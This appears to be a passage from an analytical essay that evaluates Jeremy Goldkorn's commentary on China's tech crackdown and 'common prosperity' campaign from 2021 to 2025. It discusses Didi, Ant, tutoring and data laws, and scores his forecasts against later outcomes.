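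A week later, in *Editor's note for Wednesday, August 25, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) cited new guidelines for teaching Xi's thought from primary school to university as proof that China was becoming much more authoritarian. He weighed this against new rules in Beijing meant to ease the burden on apartment renters. Xi "may be closing the Chinese mind", he wrote, but was "trying very hard to ensure the Chinese body is well fed", and comfortably housed too. He credited Xi with effort rather than success, which was fair because the rental rules were new.

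In *Editor's note for Wednesday, September 1, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) called "common prosperity" Xi's "new mantra" and applied the phrase to a pilot program to keep medical services affordable. Hospitals and clinics had kept their fees high, or raised them, after the government cut drug prices.

The "common prosperity" mantra was older than Goldkorn suggested. Minxin Pei (2021), a political scientist, found that Xi had used the phrase at his first press conference as Party leader in 2012. From 2013 to 2020 it appeared in only about 19 Chinese newspaper headlines a year, less than half the rate under his predecessor, Hu Jintao. Between 1 and 18 August 2021 it appeared in 131 headlines, but 96 of those were in newspapers from Zhejiang, a coastal province that the government had chosen to test the policy. After the *People's Daily* reported on Xi's meeting on 18 August, the phrase appeared in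 another 207 headlines before the end of the month, about three-quarters of them in national papers or papers from other provinces. Pei concluded that the Party's propaganda department had organized a national campaign.

Goldkorn was therefore right that something had changed in August, but the change was in the volume of propaganda, not the idea. Pei also found few specific policies behind the slogan. Xi wanted a large middle class with small groups of rich and poor, and "significant" progress by 2035. But the main planning document for Zhejiang did not say how the government would pay for it.

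The tutoring ban came almost a month before the national campaign, so officials cannot have been responding to that campaign. But Ren used the phrase "common prosperity" to defend the tutoring rules on 24 July, so people who followed Party language closely could connect the ban to common prosperity before Xi did in his speech.

### The "Red New Deal"

In *Editor’s note for Tuesday, September 7, 2021*, Goldkorn (2021) introduced "Red New Deal" as a phrase the staff had been "knocking around" and asked readers what they thought. The phrase covered Xi's crackdown on business, technology and culture, along with related policies meant to weaken business titans, reduce inequality and "head off ideological and political challenges" to the Party. The name recalls the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s program of economic relief and reform.

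Two days later SupChina published its tracker under that name. Its unsigned introduction said "red" referred both to the actions' "old-fashioned communist rationale" and to the companies that were "going to bleed" if they got in the government's way. The label combined a promise to the public with a threat to business, much as Goldkorn had done in his notes. It also treated the actions as one program, though five weeks earlier he and Che had called them a bundle of different things.

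The tracker listed 17 areas in mid-September and 19 by 26 October, but these numbers are a poor measure of how far the crackdown had spread because the entries varied so much in importance. One described the near destruction of the tutoring industry, while another concerned excessive packaging for food and cosmetics. The entry on virtual reality relied on a commentary in a state-owned newspaper, which warned investors that they would "be burnt", and the one on high-frequency stock trading also cited only a newspaper. The more substantial entry on algorithms covered new guidelines that called for greater transparency, limited the keywords companies could use, protected couriers whose schedules were set by software, and stopped companies from treating customers differently according to their preferences. The staff saw some of these rules as old-fashioned censorship and others as similar to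 familiar Western complaints about big technology companies.

### The September debate

Goldkorn and Kaiser Kuo discussed the label on the Sinica Podcast that month. Their guests were Lizzi Lee, an economist turned journalist, and Jude Blanchette, who studied Chinese politics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In the transcript, The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal*, Goldkorn asked listeners to "hold two ideas in our head at the same time". The first was that Xi had crushed every threat to his own rule and the Party's, and would continue to do so. The second was that his government was also trying to achieve social goods such as fair pay for gig workers, an education system that favored urban elites less, and billionaires who paid their taxes.

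The two ideas are compatible, and the second may even serve the first, since a government that improves schools and wages is likely to be more popular. Together, however, they can explain almost anything, because repressive measures fit the first and helpful ones fit the second. It is therefore hard to say what action by Xi would have proved Goldkorn wrong.

Lee disputed that the actions belonged together. Stopping Ant's share sale was about monetary control, she said, whereas the Didi affair showed agencies fighting and misunderstanding one another. She compared the Alibaba case to Western scrutiny of Amazon and Google. A common cause broad enough to cover them all, such as "control", would explain very little about any of them, in her view. She thought so much was happening at once partly because officials had spent the pandemic putting off measures that might hurt growth and now had a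 backlog. Some agencies were also using powers they had recently gained. In 2015, when a regulator reported that many goods on one of Alibaba's marketplaces were fake, Jack Ma flew to Beijing to meet the regulator's head, and the report came off the agency's website later that day.

Blanchette accepted that there was a backlog but said it could not explain why officials had acted so clumsily. He pointed to the Party Congress due in late 2022, at which Xi would seek a third term. Preparations usually began about a year ahead and made the whole bureaucracy act with more urgency. He expected common prosperity to be the theme of the Congress. Blanchette said Xi knew his general direction but probably had no "master blueprint" for getting there. He was also unimpressed by analysts who found the plan in Xi's old speeches after the tutoring ban, because anyone who had seen it beforehand could have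 made a fortune betting against the shares.

Goldkorn then raised a speech that Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, had given that week. In Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Pivot to the State* (2021), Rudd argued that the "red thread" running through the crackdown was Xi's decision that the Party's interests required a turn from the market toward the state. He attributed this turn to ideology, an aging and shrinking population, and economic separation from the United States. Lee objected that Rudd offered a grand theory without citations. She wanted a hypothesis that evidence could disprove. Blanchette replied that the state sector and Party control had been growing since about 2015, so Rudd's theory could not explain what was new in 2021.

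Rudd's partial answer was that in 2017 the Party had given itself ideological permission to intervene, and that the trade war, the pandemic and Joe Biden's refusal to change course on China then persuaded Xi to go further. That could explain why Xi acted after 2020, but not why he targeted tutors and video games. Goldkorn joked that "the needle hasn't been red threaded properly". He still suspected a link between the crackdown and China's efforts to depend less on the outside world, and mentioned new limits on foreigners teaching English online.

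Goldkorn's best argument was that the crackdown was conducted like the Party's campaigns of the 1950s. People were comparing it to the Cultural Revolution because state media websites had republished a blogger's essay announcing a "profound revolution". A few days before Goldkorn's comments, Fortune (2021) had dismissed that comparison as hyperbole, while accepting that Xi had made a significant change in policy. Goldkorn called the comparison "just meaningless". In the 1950s campaigns, he said, the Party built a movement out of slogans and "multiple organs doing different things", which might or might not be under a leader's direct command. Kuo compared this to billionaires "voluntarily" giving up profits, and Goldkorn compared it to landlords handing over their property.

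Lee agreed that the fierce language was similar, but she thought Xi wanted to redirect entrepreneurs' energies, whereas the Party of the 1950s had set out to eliminate them as a class. Her point limits what the comparison can predict, because a company that Xi wants to redirect has a future. But it doesn't undermine Goldkorn's description of the method, which resolves much of her own objection. If officials in many agencies compete to show their zeal for a slogan, their actions can be connected without anyone having planned them together. Pei's count of headlines supports this account for the weeks after 17 August. The account fits Ant less well, because officials stopped its listing before even the slogan about disorderly capital had become prominent.

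When the Party called for a "civilized internet", Goldkorn wrote "Everything old is new again" in The China Project's *Editor’s note for Tuesday, September 14, 2021* (2021) and reminded readers of the 2006 campaign of the same name.

He also said on the podcast that there was "quite a lot of popular support for much of what is going on", along with anxiety about where it would lead. His evidence was what colleagues in China had told him and a colleague's reporting on social media, where people complained about overwork and the power of internet companies. He joked about speaking for 1.4 billion people. Such complaints show that the companies were unpopular, but not that people approved of the regulators' actions. Lee gave a more precise account of the tutoring ban, saying that many parents had welcomed it at first but then realized that competition for school places remained. Families were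 already looking for ways around the rules, and "nannies" with doctorates in physics had appeared on the job market.

The four met again on 10 November for The China Project's *An economy reforged* (2021), after the Party had published excerpts from Xi's August speech. Both guests had moved toward Goldkorn's position. Lee said she had failed to "see the forest for the trees", especially on social questions. Xi's warning in the speech against "lying flat", young people's term for opting out of the rat race, helped her connect the social measures with the economic ones. Blanchette said that Xi had now "packaged it all together" and that "Red New Deal" understated the change, though he still left out Didi's listing. Their change of mind strengthens the case that Xi had a common program by the autumn. It is weaker evidence about how the crackdown began, because a leader can give one name to measures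 his agencies started for separate reasons.

### Data law and the two ideas

In October, Goldkorn applied the same two ideas to China's new data laws on a podcast run by Orchid, a company that sells a privacy network. According to Orchid's *SupChina’s Jeremy Goldkorn on Data Privacy Laws and Political Control in China* (2021), he said that many of the new rules would "in theory" protect consumers' privacy, and that plenty of people would be happy to see Alibaba and Tencent lose power. But he said the Party also wanted to decide for itself which data were "sensitive", and would gather as much data as it could. He expected even well-meant rules to come with "a reassertion of its dominance over economic, social, and political life".

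This claim is more exact than the one he made on the podcast in September, because he identifies who gains a power and who loses it. A law can stop a shopping app from selling a customer's address without stopping the police from asking for it. Goldkorn thought it was too early to judge the effects on ordinary consumers, and the main privacy law had not yet come into force. That month the industry ministry published draft rules that let organizations themselves assess the security of their ordinary data, but the ministry defined "core data", the kind that could seriously threaten national or economic interests.

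## The easing of the crackdown and Goldkorn's forecasts, 2022 to 2026

### Liu He reassures the markets

By February 2022 the companies in the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong, had lost $1.6 trillion in market value in a year, according to Fortune (2022). Over the next eighteen months officials went from punishing these companies to praising them. Goldkorn followed the change mostly in brief newsletter comments and interviews, so there is less of his reasoning to examine than for 2020 and 2021.

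On 14 March 2022 Chinese shares in Hong Kong had their worst day since the global financial crisis. In *Editor's Note for Monday, March 14, 2022*, Goldkorn (2022) blamed the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the Omicron outbreak in China and uncertainty in both countries over the rules for overseas listings. He expected "a rough season". Two days later Vice Premier Liu He, who oversaw economic policy, called an urgent meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee, which promised "market-friendly policies", as Levine and Li (2022) reported in *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground*. Many Chinese shares made double-digit gains that week. Chandler (2022) reported in *China's economic pledge stoked investor euphoria* that by the weekend analysts were wondering whether Xi had really changed course.

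Goldkorn put a similar question to Stephen Roach on 28 April, in *The China cushion has deflated*. After Roach blamed China's slowdown on lockdowns, debt reduction in the property sector and the war in Ukraine, Goldkorn pointed out that he had left out common prosperity and the tech crackdown. Roach replied that both were just as important but would do their damage more slowly, by holding back productivity, and that he had stopped at three causes out of an old Wall Street habit. Goldkorn thought Liu He and others were "pushing back a little bit" against the crackdown, but Roach saw no real debate because Xi's tight control had shut it down. Goldkorn also wondered whether he and Roach were overreacting to the Shanghai lockdown, given how well China had built its infrastructure.

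He was less hesitant the next day, when the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, promised to support the platform economy and news broke of a planned symposium with the big internet companies. Investors had reacted "like jonesing junkies" given a few pills, Goldkorn (2022) wrote in *Xi Jinping’s quagmire*, and "I don't think the rally will last long." He mainly cited Xi's adherence to zero-Covid while the economy sank and his embrace of Russia during an unpopular war, rather than regulation. Bill Bishop, whose newsletter Goldkorn had quoted on Didi, was also unconvinced, but his doubts were about the regulators. Sinocism's *Politburo on capital; Mass testing; Beijing outbreak; Blinken speech on US-China* counted 26 mentions of "oversight" in the official account of a Politburo study session that afternoon.

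The rally lasted longer than Goldkorn expected. Chandler (2022), in *From ‘uninvestable’ to irresistible*, reported in late June that Chinese internet shares were outperforming a falling American market. But in August Chandler (2022) described formerly committed investors in these companies selling billions of dollars of shares, and in late October, after the Party Congress gave Xi a third term, the index fell below its March low. Goldkorn was right about the direction but about six months early, and an investor who acted on his note in April would have missed at least two months of gains.

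In May he asked Anne Stevenson-Yang, an investment analyst who had been pessimistic about China since 2008, whether "the Cassandras" were about to be proved right. He sensed that American investors had come to share her view in the previous month or two. In the same conversation, published as *Exactly how pessimistic are you about the Chinese economy?* (Goldkorn, 2022), he dated his own "bad attitude" to 2009, when censors blocked his website. Stevenson-Yang answered that China's growth had always depended on capital investment and that the country had now reached the limit of its debt. On her account, the boom would have ended even without the tech crackdown.

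Liu He went further on 17 May and backed technology companies' share sales at home and abroad, according to the official report translated in DigiChina's *Liu He* (2022). SupChina warned in the headline of its article on the meeting that a softer tone did not mean the crackdown was over.

### Didi's fine

Didi's shares stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, less than a year after the listing. On 21 July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan and, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), called its conduct "despicable". Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) reported that the CAC had found 16 violations, including illegal collection of facial recognition data, and fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each.

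Caixin put Didi's 2021 revenue at 178 billion yuan, which makes the fine about 4.5 per cent of that year's revenue. The Personal Information Protection Law allows at most 5 per cent. SAMR had fined Alibaba 4 per cent under a law that allowed 10, so Didi's fine was much closer to the legal limit. The CAC also relied partly on a law that came into force four months after its investigation began.

Goldkorn had treated the opening of the Didi case as a turning point in US-China financial relations, but he did not discuss its end in *Editor's Note for Thursday, July 21, 2022* (Goldkorn, 2022), which was about Taiwan. The note's words of the day were "unfinished building" and "stop paying the mortgage", from a top story about China's property troubles.

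Triolo and Hirson had thought Didi should be able to pass its review. It resumed normal business in January 2023, but only after eighteen months without new users, a $1.2 billion fine and the loss of its New York listing.

### "Quite a change of tune"

In the same month, Jack Ma gave up control of Ant. Ten people, including Ma, managers and staff, would now vote their shares independently (Chen, 2023, *Chinese billionaire Jack Ma cedes control of fintech giant Ant Group*). A senior banking official said that the crackdown was largely complete, according to The China Project's *Jack Ma will no longer pull the strings at Ant*. The state also took a 1 per cent "golden share" in an Alibaba subsidiary. MERICS, a German research institute on China, said the share came with a board seat and some power to review content. A stake that small brings in almost no money. It is valuable to the state because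 the board seat lets officials influence decisions from inside the company instead of summoning its managers afterwards.

In March 2023, Xi told the annual meeting of the legislature and its advisory body that private entrepreneurs were "our own people". In *Editor's note for March 7, 2023*, Goldkorn (2023) called the phrase "a welcome, but also a warning!" He thought Xi believed that the Party could play a larger part in the market economy while increasingly telling companies what to do.

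On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and also fined Tencent. Chen and Liu (2023), in *Ant Group gets ‘very manageable’ $984 million fine*, took the two penalties as a sign that the crackdown was over. The phrase of the week in Goldkorn's newsletter was "The other shoe has finally dropped", borrowed from a financial commentator. But Xie and Zhen (2023) reported in *Global investors relieved by China tech rebound, but not convinced yet* that technology shares "barely rallied", because the news also reminded fund managers how fickle Chinese regulation could be.

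Five days after the fine, Premier Li Qiang met executives from nearly a dozen internet companies and praised them for creating demand, jobs and innovation. Goldkorn (2023), in *Editor's note for July 13, 2023*, called this "quite a change of tune" and a sign of how worried the government was about the economy and "the timidity of the animal spirits of investors and entrepreneurs". The banking official said the regulators had finished their work. Both explanations may be true, but Goldkorn's better fits the tone of the meeting, because the premier would not have needed to flatter the companies if the regulators had merely finished their work.

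A week later the Party and the State Council published a plan to support private business. Goldkorn (2023) wrote in *Editor’s note for July 20, 2023* that Beijing had "effectively declared an end" to the crackdown, and he compared the reversal to how suddenly it had abandoned zero-Covid the previous winter. He asked whether the owners of small and medium-sized companies would be reassured.

The China Project closed that November, so he did not cover the later steps there. On 17 February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma, and urged those who had got rich first to promote common prosperity. On 30 April the legislature passed the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on 20 May. "A welcome, but also a warning" describes the law well. It promises private companies equal treatment in the market and limits arbitrary fines, but it also requires the private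 economy to develop under the Party's leadership.

Small businesses do not seem reassured. Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?*, an outlook for 2026, put business and consumer confidence at its lowest since the 1990s. It described Xi's policy as an attempt to keep the Party's control while releasing the entrepreneurial energy he needs to compete with the United States.

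### Ant and the American listings

In November 2020, Goldkorn forecast that Ant would probably list, but it still had not done so when Ma attended Xi's meeting more than four years later. Ma's giving up control of Ant removed one political obstacle to a listing but created a technical one, because stock exchanges in mainland China and Hong Kong require a period of stable control before a company may list. Liu (2023), in *With Jack Ma stepping back from Ant*, expected this requirement to delay an offering until at least 2024.

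His suggestion that the sale might still be the world's biggest looks much worse. *Alibaba and Tencent buoyed by hope of end to tech crackdown* (Murdoch and Zhu, 2023) reports that after the July 2023 fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at 75 per cent below its valuation in the abandoned offering. Ant had "made the correct adjustments", in Goldkorn's phrase, but they had removed much of what made it valuable. At the buyback price, the stake investors had been ready to buy for $37 billion would have raised about $9 billion. Saudi Aramco, which held the record when Goldkorn wrote, had raised $25.6 billion in 2019.

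He had also expected Chinese companies to keep listing in the United States unless Washington shut them out. Washington came close to doing so, but the threat of mass expulsion receded in December 2022, when American audit inspectors announced that they had full access to the Chinese accounting firms they needed to examine. The lasting change came from Beijing, where the securities regulator published new rules in February 2023, effective from 31 March. They require companies to file with the regulator when they seek to list abroad, and let the authorities stop a listing on national security grounds. Companies with a VIE could also file if they complied with Chinese law, so officials at last gave the structure conditional recognition.

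Triolo and Hirson had predicted such a formal process. Listings in New York resumed under it, but at a smaller scale. The electric carmaker Zeekr raised about $441 million in May 2024, a tenth of what Didi had raised. Goldkorn was right that founders would still want American money, but a New York listing did not protect them from Beijing, as Didi had found.

### Innovation and new companies

The forecast of "no noticeable slowdown" in innovation and company formation is the hardest to judge. In November 2021 Bert Hofman, an economist in Singapore, warned that Beijing might discourage the entrepreneurs it needed for its technological goals, though he offered this as an opinion, without data. In September 2024 the *Financial Times*, using the Chinese database IT Juzi, reported that founders had started 51,302 companies in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023.

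The true fall was probably smaller than 98 per cent. A start-up usually enters a database of this kind when it raises money or attracts attention, which may be years after its founding, so the most recent years always look emptier than they were. The count also leaves out most ordinary small businesses. But the lag is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and a decline is consistent with other accounts of the period. Tai and Luo (2024) argued that private companies were finding it increasingly difficult to innovate, attract investment and create jobs for young people.

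It is unclear how much of this the crackdown caused. The *Financial Times* figures peaked two years before officials stopped Ant's listing. Zero-Covid then closed shops and offices until the end of 2022, the property slump made households poorer and more cautious, and American restrictions discouraged the dollar funds that had paid for much of the earlier boom. Comparing the industries that regulators targeted with those they left alone, before and after November 2020, would be the best way to isolate the crackdown's effect, but it would still mislead. The government was steering money out of online services and into semiconductors at the same time, so some of the loss in one group would show up as a gain in the other.

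Innovation held up better than company formation. DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company founded in 2023, impressed foreign engineers with its models in January 2025, and its founder attended Xi's meeting the next month. The models are good evidence of Chinese engineering ability, but the founder had funded the company from his own hedge fund and had not needed outside investors, so its success is weak evidence that venture investment had recovered. Goldkorn seems to have given up the more optimistic half of the forecast by July 2023, since "timidity" among entrepreneurs is close to the slowdown he had thought unlikely.

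| Forecast of November 2020 | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ant will probably list at some point | Unfulfilled by February 2025 | Ma gave up control in January 2023 and Ant paid its fine in July, without a listing |
| The sale may still be the world's biggest | Very unlikely | Buyback at a 75 per cent discount (Murdoch and Zhu) |
| State banks and UnionPay will gain business | Plausible but unproven | Ant's lower value does not show who took its customers |
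| The Party's methods are unlikely to end in the technology companies' demise | Right for the big platforms, wrong for many tutoring companies | Didi back in business in January 2023 (MERICS) |
| No noticeable slowdown in innovation or company formation | Probably wrong on company formation, largely right on innovation | Start-up counts, with the crackdown's share unclear |
| Chinese companies will keep listing in the United States | Right, but at a much smaller scale | Zeekr's sale in 2024 and the filing rules of 2023 |

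The big platforms survived, but their owners lost heavily. Alibaba's shares were still down about 70 per cent from late 2020 when the company announced in March 2023 that it would split into six units, as Horwitz (2023) reported in *Alibaba to break up empire into six units*.

### Did the state deliver social goods?

In September 2021, Goldkorn asked his listeners to believe that Xi was both crushing threats to his power and pursuing real social benefits. The pursuit of those benefits has had mixed results.

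After the government closed tutoring companies, the education ministry counted 9,728 businesses offering classroom tutoring in school subjects in February 2022, down from about 124,000 before the ban. The ministry was reporting on its own policy, and its count doesn't measure how many lessons continued privately. Chinascope (2022) summarized a Taiwanese news agency's interview with a mother named Fan, who was saving money but spending more time teaching her daughter, and not as well as the tutors had. She struggled to find an underground tutor because other parents kept the names to themselves. Some feared that an informer would tell the authorities, and others did not want their children's classmates to have the same help. One family's experience is little evidence about costs across China, but it illustrates the weakness in Goldkorn's hope that most parents would settle for free lessons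 from the state, since the parents around Fan were still competing and had become more secretive about it.

Delivery workers waited longer for better treatment. In February 2025, two days after Xi's meeting with the entrepreneurs, JD.com said it would pay social insurance for its full-time food couriers, and Meituan promised similar coverage. Officials had been pressing the platforms on this treatment since 2021. But JD had also just entered food delivery and needed to recruit couriers from Meituan, so competition may have helped couriers as much as the common prosperity policy did.

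The state mostly held back on redistribution. A tax on homes was the obvious way to narrow the wealth gap, and in October 2021 the legislature authorized wider trials of one. But on 16 March 2022, the day of Liu He's meeting, the finance ministry said that conditions were not right to expand the trials that year. Officials were trying to rescue the property market by then, and a new tax would have pushed prices down further. Goldkorn had credited Xi in August 2021 with trying to keep people well fed and housed, but when that effort threatened growth, Xi's government put growth first.

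### Scholars on the motives

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives the fullest account of why Chinese regulation swings from one extreme to the other. She describes a hierarchy in which regulators follow the top leaders' cues. While the leaders want growth, agencies leave successful companies alone, and problems build up. Once the leaders become alarmed, each agency has reason to show its zeal, and neither the courts nor the companies can do much to restrain it. The agencies go too far, investors flee, growth suffers, and the leaders order a retreat.

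Goldkorn had described much of this sequence in his 2013 account of the "Civilised Internet" campaign. Zhang adds the retreat and gives a reason for each turn that does not depend on Xi's temper. She can therefore explain why regulators who had tolerated Ant's conduct for years attacked it all at once, which had puzzled Goldkorn in 2020. Her essay on Didi, *The Didi Case and the Party’s Influence over Data Enforcement* (Zhang), makes the related point that an agency eager to act will use whatever power it has, as the CAC did when it stretched its review procedure to cover a foreign listing.

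Her model is less helpful about the choice of targets, because regulators' incentives don't explain why the leaders took alarm at Jack Ma's speech or at mathematics lessons. Goldkorn's view that the Party dislikes any rival for control over society still helps here, though it explains some targets better than others. In January 2023, one contributor to a DigiChina forum objected to putting tutoring, video games and "sissy boys" in the same category as the regulation of algorithms. The contributor attributed the first three to Xi's ideology and ordinary Chinese censorship, and the regulation of algorithms to a worldwide need for oversight of technology. SupChina's "Red New Deal" had grouped all of these together.

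A contributor to ChinaFile's *Is Beijing Changing Tack on Big Tech?* offered a simpler reason for the timing. Beijing had merged three weaker agencies into SAMR in 2018, and two years later the new regulator was ready to act. There was also a window in 2021, between the first wave of the pandemic and the 2022 Party Congress, when officials would want calm. This explanation fits the Alibaba case, which SAMR handled, better than the Ant case, in which other authorities stopped the listing.
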